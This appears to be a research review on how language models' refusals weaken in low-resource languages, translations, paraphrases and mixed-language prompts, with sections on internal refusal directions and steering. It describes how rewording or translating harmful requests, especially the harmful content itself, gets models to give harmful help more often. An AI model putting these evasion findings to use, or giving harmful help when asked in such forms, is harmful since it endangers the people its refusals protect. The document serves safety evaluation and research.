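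### Why Gemma is the most informative case

Gemma was the only one of the four models that could often follow a Somali request. It refused 60% of the harmful requests but only 4% of the harmless ones. Its failures to refuse could therefore be evidence that refusal generalizes less far than comprehension.

Even so, Gemma's 40-point drop in refusal rate doesn't show that refusal generalizes less well than comprehension. Gemma stayed on topic for 62% of the harmless requests. If it understood the same share of the harmful requests and refused all of those, it would have refused about 62% of the harmful requests, and it actually refused 60%. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, so there could be a substantial capability-safety gap, but the data don't establish one.

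This estimate could be too favorable to Gemma. A model may refuse because it recognizes one alarming word, but to answer on topic it has to understand the whole request and write about it in Somali. Gemma also gave the most coherent compliant answers of the four models, so it evidently understood some of the requests it helped with, even though it had refused all of them in English.

The author looked for an explanation in how the models split words into tokens. All four used about 1.09 tokens per English word and between 2.20 and 2.51 per Somali word. Token counts alone don't predict refusal. Gemma split Somali words the least and refused the most requests, which fits the idea that better reading supports refusal, but Aya split them the second least and refused the fewest.

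There is stronger evidence for a real gap in Yoruba. Akinode and colleagues had people correct machine translations of JailbreakBench's matched harmful and harmless requests, then tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on both sets.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 98% | 20% |
| Harmful requests: harmful help | 2% | 58% |
| Harmless requests: refused | 41% | 15% |
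| Harmless requests: helped | 47% | 39% |

Its harm gap fell from 57 points to 5, while its ability to help with harmless requests fell by only 8, so lost comprehension can't explain the change. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers on only 61% of the Yoruba responses they checked from other models. But none of the four models in the Somali evaluation shows a similar pattern, since three couldn't help with harmless requests and the fourth refused about as often as it could follow them.

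Repeating the Somali test on models that read the language better would be more informative than adding requests. The base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 69.3% on Yu and colleagues' Somali reading questions. A larger model doesn't necessarily read Somali better. Qwen3 14B scored 35.1%, then reached 69.5% after further training on text that included Somali. Someone could give both versions of Qwen3 14B the same English safety training and see whether refusal in Somali improves along with reading.

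### The system prompt and the lone annotator

The system prompt complicates the comparison because it was in English in both conditions. It included an explicit instruction to be harmless, so it may have produced some Somali refusals that an ordinary user wouldn't see. It may also have worked less well when the request was in Somali, or made answers in English more likely. The author plans to compare no system prompt, an English one and a Somali one, which would show how much of the drop depends on the system prompt.

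Two other features of the test could have made the drop look larger. Llama, Gemma and Qwen ran compressed to about 4 bits per weight, which may damage a model's Somali more than its English. The English requests also come from public collections that developers may have used in safety training, while the Somali versions were almost certainly new to the models. Some English refusals could therefore reflect familiar wording.

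One person translated the requests, labelled the 34 responses that Claude declined to label, checked a sample of Claude's labels, and labelled the whole harmless control. In the check, that person's labels matched Claude's on all 74 responses that could be compared. As the author acknowledges, this mostly shows that the responses were easy to tell apart, and it can't reveal mistakes that come from the author's own reading of a request. In Akinode and colleagues' work, three native speakers labelled each response, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4.1's label only 65% of the time across six languages. Two newer judge models did slightly better, at 68% and 70%. It would help to have a second Somali speaker label the responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

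The control is small, and the author added it after the main experiment. With 50 requests, Qwen's helpfulness score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Gemma's 32% with a true rate of roughly 21% to 46%. That is precise enough to separate Gemma from the others. The control's main weakness is that it has no matched pairs. It also had no English version, so it can't be used to measure how much ability each model lost.

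Claude also applied the label "complied" broadly, to any substantive response to the request, however poor. Nobody rated how useful the help was, so even Qwen's four compliant answers may have contained little anyone could act on.

### Does it matter if the answer is gibberish?

A nonsensical answer to a request for a weapon doesn't help anyone build one, so counting such answers as dangerous would exaggerate the risk from these four models in Somali today. But there are good reasons to treat these answers as a different kind of safety failure.

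Unlike an incoherent answer, a clear refusal can tell a user why the model won't help and where to turn instead, which matters if the request is about self-harm. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on refusal in African languages, therefore gives a low safety score to answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent or off topic. A response to a harmful request scores high only if the model recognizes the problem and declines or redirects. Unkad Labs argues more broadly that safety behaviour that works only in English isn't safety.

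If a model avoids giving harmful help only because it handles a language poorly, that protection may also disappear as the model improves. Akinode and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's Grok on Amharic requests written for African settings. Off-target answers fell from 50.2% with Grok 3 to 27.4% with Grok 4.3, while harmful help rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Refusals rose more, from 36.7% to 54.2%, so the newer model seems to have refused most of the additional requests it understood. Harmful help fell in the other five languages tested on both versions.

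If Llama's Somali improved, its unclear answers could therefore become either refusals or harmful help, and its current refusal rate of 7% doesn't indicate which. Developers who improve a model's Somali would need to test refusal again.

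## Twenty-three languages and the signal inside the model

When Llama stopped refusing in Somali, its answers were too poor to show whether it had recognized the requests as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusal in 23 languages and also examined the models' internal activity. That activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, even in languages where the models rarely refused. Later studies disagree about how much this difference means.

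### Refusal in three groups of languages

The researchers extended PolyRefuse, a set of English requests machine-translated into other languages, and used it to test three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% and seven had between 0.1% and 1%. The six below 0.1% were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

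The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harm gap, high | Harm gap, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 | 85 points | 15 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 93 points | 60 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 | 83 points | 27 points |
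| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 | 87 points | 34 points |

Refusals of harmful prompts halved between the first group and the last, while refusals of harmless ones rose. The models' refusals therefore distinguished less well between the two kinds of prompt, and a lower willingness to refuse cannot alone explain the change. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones, almost as good a separation as in English.

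The judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to count garbled and irrelevant responses as non-refusals. Unclear output could therefore account for much of the fall in refusals, as it did in Somali, and the study can't show how often the models gave harmful help.

Refusal rates can vary with the judge. GPT-4o mini judged that Llama refused 50.5% of the harmful prompts in Korean, while a second judge, PolyGuard, put the figure at about 96%. PolyGuard doesn't cover the six low-resource languages, but a third judge, Qwen3Guard, covers four of them. Its average refusal rates for harmful prompts in those four were within 4 percentage points of GPT-4o mini's, so the large drop in refusals in those languages doesn't seem to depend on the judge.

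### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and still not refused. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the model needs to learn more about how people express harm in Khmer, while in the second it may only need a better link between recognition and refusal.

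The distinction also matters for the capability-safety gap. Refusal clearly lags behind comprehension if the model recognizes that a request is harmful but complies anyway. If it doesn't recognize the harm, it may have failed to refuse because it didn't understand the request. In an intermediate case, the model understands an instruction well enough to follow it but misses what makes it harmful.

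### From internal activity to a score

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5 7B). Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers give a point on a map. If harmful prompts tend to lie in one region and harmless ones in another, a prompt's harmfulness score is its position along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful average.

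Aziz and colleagues took the list for the last token of each prompt at one layer. They averaged the lists for harmful and harmless prompts separately, then subtracted:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here μ is an average list, h(x) is the list for prompt x, and the double bars mean length. Dividing by that length gives v a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

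Suppose each list had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 1) and a harmless average of (1, −2). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt at (3, 2) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. The harmful average scores 4.6 and the harmless average −0.4, so the new prompt looks more like the harmful prompts.

The researchers computed the direction v from only the ten high-resource languages. They could then test whether v also separated harmful from harmless prompts in Khmer and Amharic, which they had left out.

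AUC measures that separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 4, 3 and 1 and three harmless ones score 2, 0 and −1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89.

AUC doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If every score in the example falls by 3, the AUC is still 0.89. But if the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 2.5, it refuses two of the three harmful prompts before the shift and none after it. A model could therefore keep all the information it needs to recognize harm and still stop refusing.

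### Separation without refusal

The scores in the low-resource languages resembled this example. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. Harmful prompts scored lower on average than in high-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Weakening it reduced refusal in high-resource languages, and strengthening it restored some refusal in low-resource ones, though reaching the highest refusal rate there required more strengthening. The direction is therefore connected to refusal and isn't only a statistical by-product of the prompts.

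They then tried to repair the failures without retraining the models. A small classifier used the model's internal activity to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. The researchers strengthened the direction while the model answered prompts classified as harmful, and suppressed it for the rest. One version of the classifier used only data from high-resource languages. Another also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to adjust its threshold. The table shows the average harm gap in the six low-resource languages.

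| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With target-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 points | 38.6 points | 42.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 points | 75.6 points | 79.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 points | 19.0 points | 41.5 points |

With the target-language prompts, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts, but only from about 10% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Llama got worse without the target-language prompts, so a threshold that works in English or French can fail in Khmer.

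A low score can't be the whole explanation, though. In Qwen, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts correctly. Yet for 52.1% of all the harmful Amharic prompts, the classifier flagged the prompt and the researchers strengthened the direction, but Qwen still didn't refuse. Perhaps Qwen couldn't write a recognizable refusal in Amharic. The judge would have counted a garbled attempt as a non-refusal. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, by contrast, the classifier had mistaken a harmful prompt for a harmless one.

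Aziz and colleagues' title describes these as failures of action, not representation. They conclude more cautiously that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The results support this conclusion better than the title, because a weak or crude signal could also produce a high AUC on these prompts.

### The case for weaker recognition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who created PolyRefuse, had reached a different view in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They compared 14 languages and concluded that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. Prompts the models had failed to refuse lay between the harmful and harmless groups.

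Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and better separated groups. English had the highest score in all three models they measured, but the other languages fit the explanation less well. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, yet Llama failed to refuse 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful prompts lying unusually close together, which raises the score even when the groups are badly separated. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of whether a model recognizes harm.

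Changing the harmless prompts gives a better argument for weaker recognition. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from a general collection of everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful ones in subject, style and length as well as in harm. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that a classifier given only the length of each prompt reached an AUC of 0.69 on a similar pair of collections.

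They replaced both sets with prompts from XSTest, in which the harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. Prompt length then barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.53. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activity for the English prompts and applied it to translations in nine languages. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages.

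| Language | Qwen, everyday prompts | Qwen, XSTest | Aya, everyday prompts | Aya, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In Amharic, the signal seemed almost perfect with everyday prompts but was close to chance with XSTest. Balani and Panda conclude that a high AUC against unrelated harmless prompts can't show that a model's representation of harm survives translation.

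Poor translations don't fully explain the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and found that the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well. But Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Splitting words into many tokens may contribute, although the drop was far smaller in Hindi than in Amharic, even though Qwen uses slightly more tokens per English word for Hindi. With only nine languages, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this splitting from that of scarce training data.

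Their test also has weaknesses. They describe XSTest's 200 "harmful" prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, presumably by mistake, since XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. More seriously, they trained the classifier on the English versions of the same prompts it later scored in translation. Zhang and colleagues withdrew a result after finding that a classifier trained this way was partly recognizing individual requests, so the near-perfect figures for French could be too high. The low figures for Amharic are harder to dismiss, because the classifier failed despite the same advantage.

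### A weak signal in English too

A low AUC doesn't prove that a model fails to understand a prompt, either. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested directions like Aziz and colleagues' in English, which the models understand. The main test had 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. AUC was at least 0.996 in all five models on broad collections of prompts, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. Thresholds set on the broad collections flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69 to 99% of the harmless ones.

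These directions seem to have detected dangerous subjects more than harmful intentions. But when Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs, the classifiers distinguished the two in all three models tested, so the models contained information that the original directions had missed.

The same may be true in Amharic. Balani and Panda trained their classifier only on English, so its failure could mean either that Amharic prompts carry no signal of harm or that the signal takes another form. Training on some Amharic prompts and testing on others would help show which is true.

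In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of 18 languages. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 385 harmful requests as a harmless one of similar structure and length. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence became a request for a letter encouraging peace. In moderately resourced languages, such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85, even where refusal often failed. In Yoruba and Zulu, they approached chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models often represent harm without acting on it in moderately resourced languages, but that the representation breaks down in the least-resourced ones.

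This is a plausible way to reconcile the two views, although the test is easier to pass than it looks. A classifier can separate "inciting violence" from "encouraging peace" by detecting unpleasant words, without detecting what the request is for. The researchers also counted every coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Their automatic coherence check covered only features such as language and length, so a fluent but irrelevant answer would have passed.

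### Is the direction the same in every language?

If models use one direction for refusal in all languages, safety training in English could plausibly protect speakers of every language a model understands. The idea of a single direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reported that changing one direction could reduce refusal of harmful requests or make a model refuse harmless ones. Most of that work was in English. Wang and colleagues found that a direction derived from English also affected refusal in their 13 other languages, as did directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai. They called the direction universal across languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

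Yoruba was the only tested language with very weak refusal, and the effect was smaller there. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma reduced failures to refuse to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B. The middle column shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful prompts.

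| Language | Not refused, unmodified | Not refused, English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The English direction worked in all three languages, but much less completely in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusal in those languages. Ivanova concludes that languages share a refusal direction to varying degrees. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did resemble the English one, but the resemblance was strongest at layers other than the one used for the main test. A researcher who looks at only one layer could therefore miss a signal in the others.

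Ivanova didn't report how often the strengthened model refused harmless prompts, so some of the improvement in Bashkir and Tajik could be indiscriminate refusal. The study also covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

The strongest case against a shared direction is Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They had native speakers correct translated prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and write versions adapted to local culture. For each language they computed r, the average internal activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then measured how much of the English difference reappeared:

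share retained = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

The share retained equals the cosine of the angle between the two differences, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the length ratio about 0.59, so the share retained was 27%. In the other eleven combinations of language and model in the main results, the share was between −7% and 9% for the translated prompts. The differences in those languages were at least a quarter as long as in English, so the shares were low mainly because the differences pointed in a different direction from the English one. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results.

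A language can retain only a small positive share of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts and still separate them well. If the two groups are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Twi, Twi retains 10% of the gap. AUC in Twi could still be close to 1 if the scores within each group vary by much less than 1 unit. Aziz and colleagues' AUC and Oppong and colleagues' percentage can therefore both be correct for the same language.

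A negative share is harder to reconcile, because it means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found this for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5, where Aziz and colleagues found clear separation, with harmful prompts scoring higher. The studies used different prompts and possibly different layers, and one took its direction from English while the other pooled ten languages. Applying both measures to the same prompts and layers would show which of these differences matters.

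Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase, and got an average of about 1%. They conclude that the models almost never start to refuse. For Swahili, the average was 0.2%, yet Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili prompts and Llama refused 38.6%. The two studies used different prompts, but a short list of phrases also misses many refusals. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that garbled output and the splitting of words into many tokens may have affected their results, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

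Better evidence that a model can recognize harm without refusing comes from Sarvam-30B, which its developer designed for English and the major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam in the model's middle layers had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English one. The activity that produced a refusal came later and lay in a nearly unrelated direction. Each harmful prompt had a matched harmless one, so a difference in subject can't easily explain the result. Strengthening the harm direction made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. English still had the strongest signal, and the result may not extend to languages the model barely knows.

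### Does a decodable signal count as comprehension?

A model has to use what it has understood to decode a request or answer questions about it. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity shows what a researcher can extract, but the model itself may be unable to use that information. Nor is better-than-chance classification enough to show that a model recognizes harm, since prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on one set of prompts.

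The causal tests partly answer this objection, because changing the direction changes refusal. But strengthening the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A refusal produced this way shows that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that the model understood the text.

Models look weaker on direct tests of ability than on AUC. Aziz and colleagues gave their models a translated multiple-choice exam in four of the low-resource languages to check that their repair did no damage. Before the repair, Gemma scored 23–29%, Qwen 26–28%, and Llama 25–35%, where guessing would give 25%. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave less harmful help when requests were translated, but they also understood the requests less well and failed at tasks they attempted.

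An exam can also understate comprehension. Gemma scored 29% in Swahili, yet it refused 86% of the harmful prompts and only 1% of the harmless ones. It must have picked up something about the prompts' content, even if only their subject.

These results fit a model that often detects a dangerous subject in a language it otherwise understands poorly. Such a model would have a high AUC against everyday prompts, a much lower one against look-alikes, and weak exam scores. It also couldn't have helped with some of the requests behind the fall from 87.9% to 43.9%. To find out how many, researchers could take the harmful requests a model failed to refuse and test whether it can state what each one asks for and help with a harmless counterpart. If it can do both, a high harmfulness score would be good evidence that it recognized the harm but still didn't refuse.

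## Paraphrases, translations and mixed languages

Large commercial models understand paraphrased English and Chinese far better than small models understand Amharic or Khmer, so lost comprehension is a much weaker explanation when a paraphrase or Chinese translation changes a large model's answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested 370 harmful requests in five forms on five large models. The average rate of harmful help hardly rose in any form, but different forms got harmful help for different requests.

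### Five forms, written in advance

The requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench. The last column of the table shows how often the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated a new version as keeping the intent of the original.

| Form | How the researchers made it | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | English, unchanged | – |
| Paraphrase | Machine translation into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back | 91.9% |
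| Chinese | Machine translation | 93.8% |
| Mixed | English sentence with noun phrases in Chinese | 94.1% |
| Indirect | DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the request as an indirect or hypothetical question | 82.4% |

Some tests ask the model under test to rewrite a request and then respond to it. The model may refuse to rewrite the request or do it badly, so the result reflects both its rewriting skill and its safety. If a different model prepares the prompts, it may also refuse to rewrite the most harmful ones, which leaves a milder set. Translation software doesn't refuse, and preparing the prompts in advance gives every model the same wording.

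The check on intent matters most for the indirect form, because it sometimes softened a request into an abstract question. A model that answers such a question may not be giving harmful help. The same judge rated the intent of the prompts and the harm in the responses, so one misreading could affect both ratings.

A person also labelled 185 responses for refusal and harmful help, without seeing the judge's labels. The person's chance-corrected agreement with the judge was 0.91 on refusal and 0.86 on harmful help. Agreement on harmful help was 0.92 for English responses and just above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language ones.

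The absolute rates still depend on the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording those instructions alone changed the measured rate of harmful responses by an average of 10.8 points across six models. Using one fixed judge for all five forms makes the comparison between forms more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Average rates

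The table gives the percentage of requests that received harmful help.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

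Averaged over the models, the rate was 12.4% for the originals and between 7.9% and 12.5% for the other forms. The researchers compared each new form with the original for each model. About one of these 20 tests would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter threshold. Six differences passed it, and in five of them the new form received less harmful help. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and responses to two changed from unsafe to safe.

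The other 14 comparisons don't rule out an effect of form. In a typical comparison only 26 requests changed, and a test on so few can reliably detect only a split of roughly 78% to 22% or wider.

A model can give less harmful help without refusing more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests but only 58.6% of the Chinese versions, even though its harmful help fell by half. About a third of its Chinese responses neither refused nor gave usable harmful detail. The researchers stopped every response at 256 tokens, so some may have ended before the harmful part.

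### The union of five forms

Different requests failed in different forms, and an average hides this. The researchers therefore also counted the union, which is the share of requests that received harmful help in at least one of the five forms:

union = share unsafe in the original form + share safe in the original form but unsafe in another

For GPT-4o mini, this is 7.6% + 9.2% = 16.8%. The last column of the table comes from a control with harmless prompts.

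| Model | Unsafe in original | Unsafe in worst single form | Union | Newly unsafe | Harmless, newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

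The models handled 5 to 13% of the requests safely in the standard form but unsafely in at least one other form. Changes in intent caused by rewording explain little of this. When the researchers dropped the versions that had lost the original intent, the share of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled unsafely in at least one form fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

A union can never shrink when someone adds another form. If a model failed on 10% of requests in each form, and the failures were independent, the union of m forms would be

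1 − (1 − 0.10)^m

which is 10% for one form, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The real failures overlapped much more than that. The researchers calculated that independent failures at the observed rates would have produced unions of 26 to 58%, whereas the actual ones were 12 to 28%.

On average, testing with one form found 53% of the requests in a model's union, and testing with three forms found 85%. These percentages would fall if a sixth form exposed new failures, so a tester can't use them to decide how many forms are enough.

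The union also counts changes in only one direction. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful help with 70 of the original requests and 25 of the indirect ones. The published rates imply that four requests became unsafe in the indirect form and 49 became safe, but only the four add to the union.

### Repeated runs

Testing a request in five forms gives a model five chances to give harmful help, and its answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. To measure this variation, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 every original request five times, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to 0. DeepSeek's wording still changed in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's label for harmful help never changed. Repetition produced no newly unsafe requests, while changing the form produced 34 for GPT-4o mini and 23 for DeepSeek.

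That is good evidence for those two models, but the researchers didn't repeat the requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase. Other models can be less stable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts five times on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of the prompts got more than one label across the five runs, and at temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. Larsen's labels separated partial from full help, so a shift between the two also counted as a change. The judge caused some of the changes. Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

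Repeating a prompt also doesn't reveal all the judge's errors. The five responses to one prompt are usually similar, so the judge will tend to make the same mistake on all of them or on none. Responses to five different forms vary more, and a single false alarm adds a request to the union. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of marking each safe response as harmful, four extra forms would make about 4% of the safely handled requests look newly unsafe. That could explain more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase, but only about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

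### A safety gap or general instability?

The researchers made the same changes of form to the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. For 6 to 18% of them, a model answered the original but refused at least one other version. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models on five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts. They also found models that refused one wording and accepted a close paraphrase.

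This looks more like general instability than a loss of safety. A change of form seems to change whether models answer borderline requests, in both directions. If it specifically weakened refusal, harmful help would become more common on average, and models would have no reason to refuse harmless prompts more often. The evidence is limited because the harmless prompts weren't matched to the harmful ones.

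The experiment also doesn't measure ability, so it can't establish a capability-safety gap. A fair comparison would measure the share of ordinary questions that a model answers correctly in plain English but gets wrong in at least one other form. If that share were also 5 to 13%, refusal would be about as stable as the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

General instability is still a safety problem because a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and needs only one version to succeed. The share of requests for which at least one version succeeds is therefore a more useful estimate of that risk than the average success rate across versions.

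### Translating part of a request

Some of the same researchers then found a more consistent effect in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They divided each request into an instruction, such as "write a letter", and the harmful content it concerned. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine combinations, and left the connecting words in English. They sampled 300 of the earlier 370 requests and analysed the 190 in which they could identify both parts and whose nine versions all passed an automatic check of meaning.

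The table shows how often each model gave harmful help in the Spanish conditions.

| Model | All English | Instruction in Spanish | Harmful content in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Translating the harmful content alone had about the same effect as translating both parts. In Chinese, the pattern was similar for Gemini but weaker or absent for the other models.

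The planned analysis compared refusal rates when only the instruction was in the other language with refusal rates when only the harmful content was. Gemini refused 5.3 percentage points more often in the first case in both languages, as did DeepSeek in Spanish, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral's 13.7-point difference in Spanish was significant after correction, but the researchers added that model after seeing the first results.

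The harmful content was also longer than the instruction (about 14 Chinese characters compared with six), so the effect could come from how much text was translated rather than from that text's role in the request.

Zhou and colleagues checked comprehension by asking Gemini to identify the instruction and the harmful content in each prompt. It did so correctly for 70% of prompts. For requests where it succeeded in both versions being compared, refusal rates differed by 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3, so lost comprehension is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of Gemini's failures on this check may have been refusals to repeat harmful text, as with Claude's decoding of ciphers.

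On average across the combinations, translating the harmful content lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points in Chinese and 6.7 in Spanish, and DeepSeek's by 6.3 in Spanish. These three drops remained statistically significant after correction for all 46 tests on the two models. Instability that changed answers in both directions wouldn't produce these drops, so refusal does seem to weaken a little in these languages. The 50 harmless prompts were too few to show whether translation had a similar effect on harmless requests.

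In the first study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful help with 15.1% of requests in both English and Chinese. In the second, its rate rose from 3.2% in English to 11.1% with both parts in Chinese. Copyright requests may partly explain why only the second study found a difference. The original 370 requests included 53 for copyrighted text, none of which were among the final 190. In Larsen's data, copyright requests were by far the least stable kind, and they received full help 45.9% of the time. If Gemini often supplied copyrighted text regardless of language, those requests would have raised its English rate and partly hidden a change between languages in the other requests.

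The two studies also used different judges and different limits on response length. The second study allowed 4,096 tokens because a limit of 1,024 had cut off 10% of one model's responses, and more in some combinations than in others. The first study's limit of 256 tokens could therefore have distorted its comparison between forms.

In the second study, two people labelled 185 responses. The study's judge marked six as harmful that they considered safe, and missed one that they considered harmful, so the small percentages in the table may be somewhat too high.

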